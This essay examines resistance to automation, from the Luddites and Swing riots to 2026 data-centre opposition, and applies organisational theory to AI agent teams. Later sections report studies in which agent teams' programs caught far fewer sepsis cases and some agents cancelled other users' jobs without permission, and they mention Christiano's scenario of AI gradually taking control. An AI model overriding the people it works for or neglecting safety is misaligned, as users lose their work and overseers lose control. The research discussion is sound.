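The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička describes them as protesting against power looms, but this is true only of Lancashire. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, knitters worked on stocking frames, invented more than 200 years earlier. They broke about a thousand frames, mainly those of employers who paid less than the customary rate or made shoddy goods. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot", and some employers did raise wages for a while.

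Workers in Yorkshire objected to the machines themselves. Croppers were well-paid craftsmen who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. They first asked Parliament to enforce a Tudor statute against gig mills, machines that did part of their work, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. In 1812, croppers attacked mills and murdered a mill owner. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties and made frame-breaking a capital crime, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from five in 1806 to 72 in 1817, when about three-quarters of the croppers were out of work or only partly employed.

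The economy as a whole still needed human labour, but that did not help the croppers. Their bargaining power lasted only until their employers could replace them with machines, and few of them could vote for the Parliament that decided against them.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 provide better evidence of what makes people resist. Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, which separates grain from the husk. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

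Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, usually because a farm that had one was for sale, and added machines listed in farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 13.6% of those with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with at least one.

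This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared riots, or something else may have encouraged both. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a reason to buy a machine that had nothing to do with unrest, and found it in the soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, one with only heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.21 fewer riots on average. If soil affected riots only through the machines, then each recorded machine caused

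0.21 ÷ 0.033 ≈ 6.4 riots.

The assumption would fail if wheat districts were more rebellious for other reasons. But before 1830 they had no more unrest than other places, and their populations and poor relief were similar.

The figure of 6.4 is too high to take literally. Newspapers mentioned only a small fraction of the machines in use, so each recorded machine stands for several real ones. Even allowing for that, multiplying 6.4 by the roughly 600 recorded machines gives about 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place in these parishes. The study is convincing that the machines caused unrest, but its estimate of how much they caused is much less convincing. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed.

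Two further comparisons are more tentative but more relevant to AI. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, probably because displaced labourers could find work in those towns. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers had kept animals. People were more likely to riot when they had nothing else to live on. Human-level AI would leave displaced workers with no other industry to move to, so on this evidence it would produce more anger than earlier machines did, unless people had another source of income.

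The rioters had more success than the croppers. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, and some magistrates advised farmers to stop using them. Soldiers eventually restored order. Courts passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 were carried out, and transported hundreds of people to Australia. But Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in their 1969 history of the riots that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. An earlier working paper from the same study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. This result deserves some caution because the main text of the published article omits it. The riots also helped the cause of parliamentary reform.

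### What each kind of pressure depends on

Farm labourers rioted because their work was losing its value, and none of the steps that led them to riot required it to stay valuable. People could therefore still resist in a world with human-level AI, but some of their methods would stop working.

A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers stopped work for 148 days, partly over AI. The contract they won bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, and studios must tell writers if any material they are given was generated by AI. The studios had no other source of good scripts, and Hollywood's actors were also on strike for much of that time. If AI had been able to write equally good scripts at no greater cost, the studios could have waited until the writers ran out of money.

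A consumer boycott depends on consumers having money and on companies wanting it, but not on anyone's work. For example, shoppers' hostility and strict regulation have kept genetically modified crops off almost all European farmland since the 1990s, although American and Brazilian farmers grow them on a huge scale. Boycotts would have much less force against AI companies that sold mostly to other companies.

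Sabotage depends on access. Jedlička mentions attempts to corrupt AI training data, which people can do from outside. Employees can do far more damage, but they would lose their access along with their jobs. The largest campaign against AI in 2026 relied mainly on lawsuits, regulation and votes, which need courts and elections that the authorities respect.

### The campaign against data centres

AI runs in data centres, which need land, electricity, water and usually a permit. Americans who object to data centres therefore have leverage even if no AI company needs their work. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

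In July, New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres, for up to a year (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). MultiState, a firm that follows state politics, says that Maine's governor vetoed a state moratorium and that opponents of data centres there and elsewhere turned to ballot measures.

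By mid-November 2026, Americans had decided 47 local measures about data centres and favoured restrictions in 46 of them (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The measures that passed on 3 November included five full bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a referendum on up to $50 billion of bonds for a single project.

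The effect on construction looks much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an audit by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data to the industry. The audit found that more than 300 local moratoriums were likely to delay three projects with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, out of 21 gigawatts planned in the areas they covered. Most of the moratoriums didn't apply to the project's site, came after the project had its permit, or would expire before they could delay it. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, lists 40 sites in advanced construction that will add over 24 gigawatts in 2027.

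Data Center Watch counts projects held up by any kind of local opposition, while the audit counts only delays caused by moratoriums and leaves out a pause in Texas. Opponents have been good at keeping data centres away from their homes, but a company that loses in one town can build in another, and there is little sign that opponents have slowed AI.

Many opponents of data centres may not be trying to resist AI's effects on society. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, lists their concerns as electricity, water, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure. Boise, Idaho, banned the largest data centres when nobody had applied to build one, so local governments can act before a threat arrives. But Boise was anticipating the local effects of a data centre, whereas Jedlička's social singularity would require people to mobilise against what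 AI might do to society.

### Competition and surveillance

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken resistance to AI. A company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that replaces them, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. If companies using AI produce 10% of an industry's output and grow 10% a year faster than those that refuse to use it, they will produce half of the output after 23 years and 90% after 46, even if no company switches.

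The Yorkshire cloth trade and the data centre moratoriums both fit this argument, because opponents in one place could not stop production elsewhere. The argument applies less well to rules that cover every competitor. The Hollywood contract bound all the major studios, so none could undercut the others by replacing its writers. European farmers have grown almost no genetically modified crops for a quarter of a century, despite foreign competition. But they feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soya, and a country that banned AI at home might similarly come to depend on foreign AI. No rule currently binds every country developing AI, so competition between states is the hardest kind for resistance to overcome.

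TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that AI firms have begun suing to overturn local restrictions and have already won some cases.

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance could stop unrest before it spreads, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, comes from China. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found in a 2023 article, "AI-tocracy", that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. However, in November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against strict Covid rules despite some of the most extensive surveillance in the world. The government dropped most of the rules within weeks, although police also used phone data to track down some protesters. Surveillance has made protest riskier and probably rarer, but it has not yet enabled a government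 to prevent all protest, and the police using it in China were still human.

### When resistance is strongest

People have the most power to strike before AI can replace them, but they have the most reason to strike afterwards. A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Let d be the share of workers that AI has displaced, and suppose that the pressure they can exert together is

d × (1 − d),

where d stands for how many people have a grievance and 1 − d for how many could still disrupt the economy by stopping work. Pressure is 0.09 when AI has displaced 10% of workers, peaks at 0.25 when it has displaced half, and is back to 0.09 at 90%. The formula assumes that people who still have jobs would strike on behalf of those who don't, which they may not.

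Workers could also miss the best moment to strike. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages rise until machines have taken over most tasks, so workers would have little to complain about while their strikes could still do the most damage. Jedlička's point about expectations is therefore important. If workers acted on what they expected AI to do, as the writers did in 2023, they could bargain while they were still needed.

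Their gains would also have to last. Memphis has paused data centre construction for 135 days and New York for up to a year. The writers' contract ran for three years, so they had to negotiate again in 2026, when the studios had better AI.

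## Markets, bureaucracies and firms as systems no one fully controls

Workers who fight a new machine are often fighting the market that pushes owners to install it. A Yorkshire mill owner who refused to install gig mills would have lost business to competitors that used them, so even the owners had limited control over what happened. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think people have lived for two centuries among vast impersonal systems, such as markets, that no one fully controls. If they are right, social scientists who study markets and bureaucracies have already studied much of what people fear from AI.

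### A singularity in the past

Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that the technological singularity was the Industrial Revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. Technology grew too unpredictably to extrapolate, and it transformed how people lived, thought and organised themselves. People also built markets and modern bureaucracies, which Shalizi calls "vast, inhuman distributed systems", to process information and control one another. Shalizi writes that these systems have a "drive" to expand but avoids the word "agenda", because they have no intentions.

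Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, gives the same process no end date and treats AI as its latest stage. In a 2023 article for The Economist, Farrell and Shalizi called markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy "shoggoths", after the shapeless servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction who rebel against their masters. AI engineers had already borrowed the word for language models. These older systems can be just as indifferent to individuals, as the case of the hand weavers shows.

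Farrell and Shalizi develop the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They start with Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and early AI. Simon thought people build institutions because one mind can process very little information, and institutions help by simplifying. A price or a census category lets strangers deal with one another while ignoring most of the details.

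A simplification can benefit one side by leaving out details. In 19th-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners could then mix poor grain with just enough good grain to qualify for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. Language models simplify enormous amounts of text in a similar way. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe them as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated.

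Farrell and Shalizi use this history to argue against the idea that AI will give rulers a perfectly obedient bureaucracy. In the 1930s, the US Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. A cleverer official could better predict the results of each policy, but no calculation shows how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other. Subordinates also manipulate what their superiors see. Chinese provincial officials whose careers depended on economic growth learned to doctor the growth figures. If their superiors relied on AI-written reports instead, the officials could doctor the documents the AI read.

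Conflicts between goals would persist even with human-level AI, since they do not come from a lack of intelligence. Farrell and Shalizi are less convincing when they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Groups of AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the attack on Hugging Face is hard to describe as the behavior of something like a library or a price system.

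Farrell also concedes that the social sciences "aren't anywhere near ready" to explain AI's effects. Economics, political science and sociology grew out of 19th-century attempts to understand capitalism and the nation state, and no comparable discipline exists for AI. This weakens the claim that existing research covers the subject. Although social scientists have asked many of the right questions, they do not yet know which of their answers apply to AI.

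### What people inside the system could do

Kulveit and colleagues could accept most of this picture, but they reply that the old systems relied on people. Citing the political scientist Michael Lipsky, they write that officials apply even rigid laws with discretion and judgement.

Lipsky's 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have too many cases, too little time, and rules that are often vague or contradictory, so they have to decide whom to help first and how strictly to apply the rules. Lipsky argued that these decisions, added together, effectively become the government's policy. One welfare officer may overlook a sick claimant's late form, while another may keep people waiting until they give up. This discretion makes it difficult for a government to carry out a policy that most of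 its own staff reject.

Employees can also leave. In 1913 so many of Ford's workers in Detroit quit that the company had to hire more than 50,000 people to maintain a workforce of about 14,000. The workers had no union, but the company needed them, and in January 1914 it roughly doubled pay, to $5 a day.

Human-level AI would weaken the threat to quit just as it would weaken strikes. Its effect on discretion is less clear. According to research by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein that Farrell and Shalizi cite, a human official uses an unusual case to rethink what the policy means, while an algorithm applies the categories it has already learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence. Human-level AI would by definition handle such cases about as well as people do. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so an AI official might refuse an order.

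Copies of one AI model would tend to refuse or obey an order together. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are replaced by copies of one model that always decide alike, with the same 10% chance of refusing, it is 90%. Human officials also influence one another, so the real gap would be smaller. But whoever trains the model could also train it not to refuse, which is harder to do with thousands of civil servants. If AI replaced the officials, the protection their consciences provided would therefore last only if the people in charge of the AI wanted to keep it.

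### Delegating to someone who knows more

Other findings about organisations depend only on one party delegating work to another that has its own information and goals. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to AI.

The mine earns $2,000 if its worker finds gold and $500 otherwise. The chance of finding gold is two-thirds if the worker tries hard and one-third if not. Trying hard costs the worker the equivalent of $10, and the owner cannot see who is trying. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to make the effort, so the mine earns $1,000 on average. If the owner instead pays a bonus of w dollars for finding gold, the worker will try hard if

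(2/3)w − 10 ≥ (1/3)w,

which means that the bonus must be at least $30. (Rauba and colleagues give $100, but their own figures require only $30.) The mine now earns $1,500 on average and pays out $20 in bonuses, so the owner keeps $1,480. An owner who could see the effort would simply pay $10 for it and keep $1,490. The $10 difference goes to the worker, and economists call it an agency rent.

The miner in this calculation need not be human. An AI system that supervises other AI systems also cannot see everything they have read or how they reached their answers. The bonus is harder to translate, because nobody pays AI systems and their behaviour comes from training. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, suggest that computing power could replace wages in the model. If an AI worker had the same goals as its supervisor, it would need no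 bonus and there would be no rent. The theory therefore predicts trouble only where goals differ, as it does for people.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether delegating to agents becomes riskier as the agents become more capable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in 2019 that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals could gradually take control away from people. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses from delegation. He gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the kingdom, and doubts that more capable helpers would leave the child worse off. He argues that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to show why.

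Carlier and Davidson note that most principal-agent models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take and that courts will enforce their contract. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less able to reason than the agent. Advanced AI could break both assumptions and reason better than its principal, so it is reasonable to doubt that the losses would stay modest. But Carlier and Davidson did not find that the theory predicts disaster. They also point out that Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually large rents, because AI systems could build up influence from ordinary ones.

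In 1483 England had a twelve-year-old king, Edward V. His uncle Richard, who governed as his protector, took the throne within three months, and Edward was never seen in public again. Other regents handed over power when the child grew up. Edward was in danger less because Richard was intelligent than because no one could hold Richard to his duties. Economists' models assume that someone can.

### Accidents that nobody causes

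Organisations can also fail when everyone in them wants the same thing. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained how in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 some of the plant's water pumps stopped and pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

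Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. A plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs that might interact. In a tightly coupled system, a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture does not close the library. Extra safety devices help only up to a point, because they also add parts that can interact.

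No step in this mechanism needs human labour, and automated systems have already had accidents of this kind. On 6 May 2010 a computer program began selling $4.1 billion of American stock futures. Other trading programs reacted to it and to each other, and at one point the Dow Jones index was down about 9%. The market began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, and it regained most of the loss within half an hour. Institutions run by AI might work faster and leave less time for such pauses, but AI might also notice a stuck valve that a tired operator missed. Perrow's theory does not predict which effect would be larger.

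The theory is also difficult to test, since its supporters can say that any safe plant has not had its accident yet. Other researchers have studied organisations that handle dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. They attribute the safety record partly to a culture in which even junior sailors may stop a landing if they see something wrong. This more reassuring finding depends on people using their discretion, although developers could design AI systems to do the same.

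### Safety in teams of AI agents

Researchers can now test some of these ideas on groups with no human members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, which was one of five Claude models tested. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. These goals were incompatible. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient.

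Single agents usually gave more weight to safety than teams did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When agents had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore could not predict a team's behavior from its model's capability.

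Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage in the sepsis task but only 16% in the news task, where the result fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers did not control these behaviours, so even the 84% figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

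They also tried several remedies. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average, but improved the safety score in the news task by less than two points. Having the manager write a safety document as well brought the gains to 32 points in the sepsis task and 8.5 in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not help reliably. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not help reliably either.

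The pattern resembles what the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found in people in 1968. They had students overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure. Among those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could. But the causes may differ. People in a crowd may feel less guilty about doing nothing or worry about looking foolish. Srinivasan and colleagues think their agents mostly stayed within their assigned tasks, as their training encourages them to do. If so, different training could change how AI teams behave, while changing how human bystanders behave would be much harder.

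### One agent for everyone or one each

In many workplaces, each person will have their own AI agent, and these agents will compete for shared resources. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested such competition with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They wrote 77 scenarios in which users had to share a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. They usually ran each scenario 20 times with one agent serving everybody and 20 times with a separate agent for each user.

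The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other. For the clinic, success meant that an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got another. The other figures are shares of the best possible result.

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
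| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code-merging queue | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Code-merging queue | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured a user's explicit request about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it in time. When the researchers reran the failed Opus 5 runs and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without that change.

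Agents in larger teams also became more passive. When a team sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. People also put in less effort in groups. In the 1880s the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that when eight men pulled a rope together, all of them still pulled, but they produced only about half the combined force they could produce separately.

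Models from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group of agents can therefore become more productive overall while overriding some of the people they work for.

Paliskara and colleagues found remedies that differed from task to task. Adding a team lead helped with the computing budget, and clear instructions raised the clinic results above the single agent's. Strangers who share a resource may have no one to appoint a lead or write such instructions. The most obvious alternative, giving everyone the same agent, would hand a great deal of power to whoever controls that agent.

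Neither study tested people on the same tasks, so the results cannot show whether AI teams do better or worse than human ones. Both studies relied on AI models to judge some of the agents' behaviour, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported both. A single agent that sees every user's request also has an advantage over agents that have to ask each other.

### When every member thinks alike

The clearest difference from human groups arises because AI agents can be copies of one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put agents in groups of 16 and gave each agent one job and a choice of two servers. In one test, server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 first chose A. The ten left waiting then all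 switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. All 12 groups in this test behaved identically.

In another test, server A had failed and then recovered. Nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents still had jobs to finish, and the researchers showed them that A was working again. All nine chose A, so they completed six jobs and server B stood idle. If seven had chosen A and two B, they would have completed eight. Even if each agent had picked at random, with a seven-in-nine chance of choosing A, they would have completed about 7.4 on average.

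People seem to be better at this. In 1988 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described experiments in which people each decided whether to enter a market that had room for only some of them. Without talking to each other, they came close to the right number, which Kahneman thought looked like magic. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. People bring different experiences and tastes to a decision, while copies of a model given the same information tend to respond in the same way. Ezaki and colleagues found that giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it, spread demand more evenly in two other models.

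Economists who trust a market to spread people across jobs or goods are partly relying on the differences between those people. Their finding might apply to AI agents if many companies supplied very different models, but not if most agents were copies of a few models. This is a good reason to doubt that some findings about markets would apply to AI, and it holds whether or not anyone needs human labour.

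### Organisations with no human members

Research on organisations remains relevant when AI replaces the staff, because some of the problems it describes can arise whether people or AI do the work. Dividing up a task can leave nobody responsible for the whole, and hidden information can distort what supervisors know. Dismissing all of this research because its subjects were human would be special pleading.

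However, most of these findings are about why organisations fail to achieve their own goals. They don't explain why those goals would include people's welfare. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment helped patients because the researchers had told the team to catch as many cases as possible. In a health service that no longer aimed to help patients, the same kind of management could make staff better at cutting costs.

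The same research offers some reassurance to people who fear a ruler with total control. Farrell and Shalizi tentatively expect AI-run bureaucracies to be harder to control than either their critics fear or their supporters hope. Even a dictator with a ministry full of AI agents would have to rely on incomplete reports and give conflicting orders. But a ruler's lack of control does not automatically benefit citizens. In the offices Lipsky described, citizens sometimes benefited because officials with room to bend the rules could sympathise with them.
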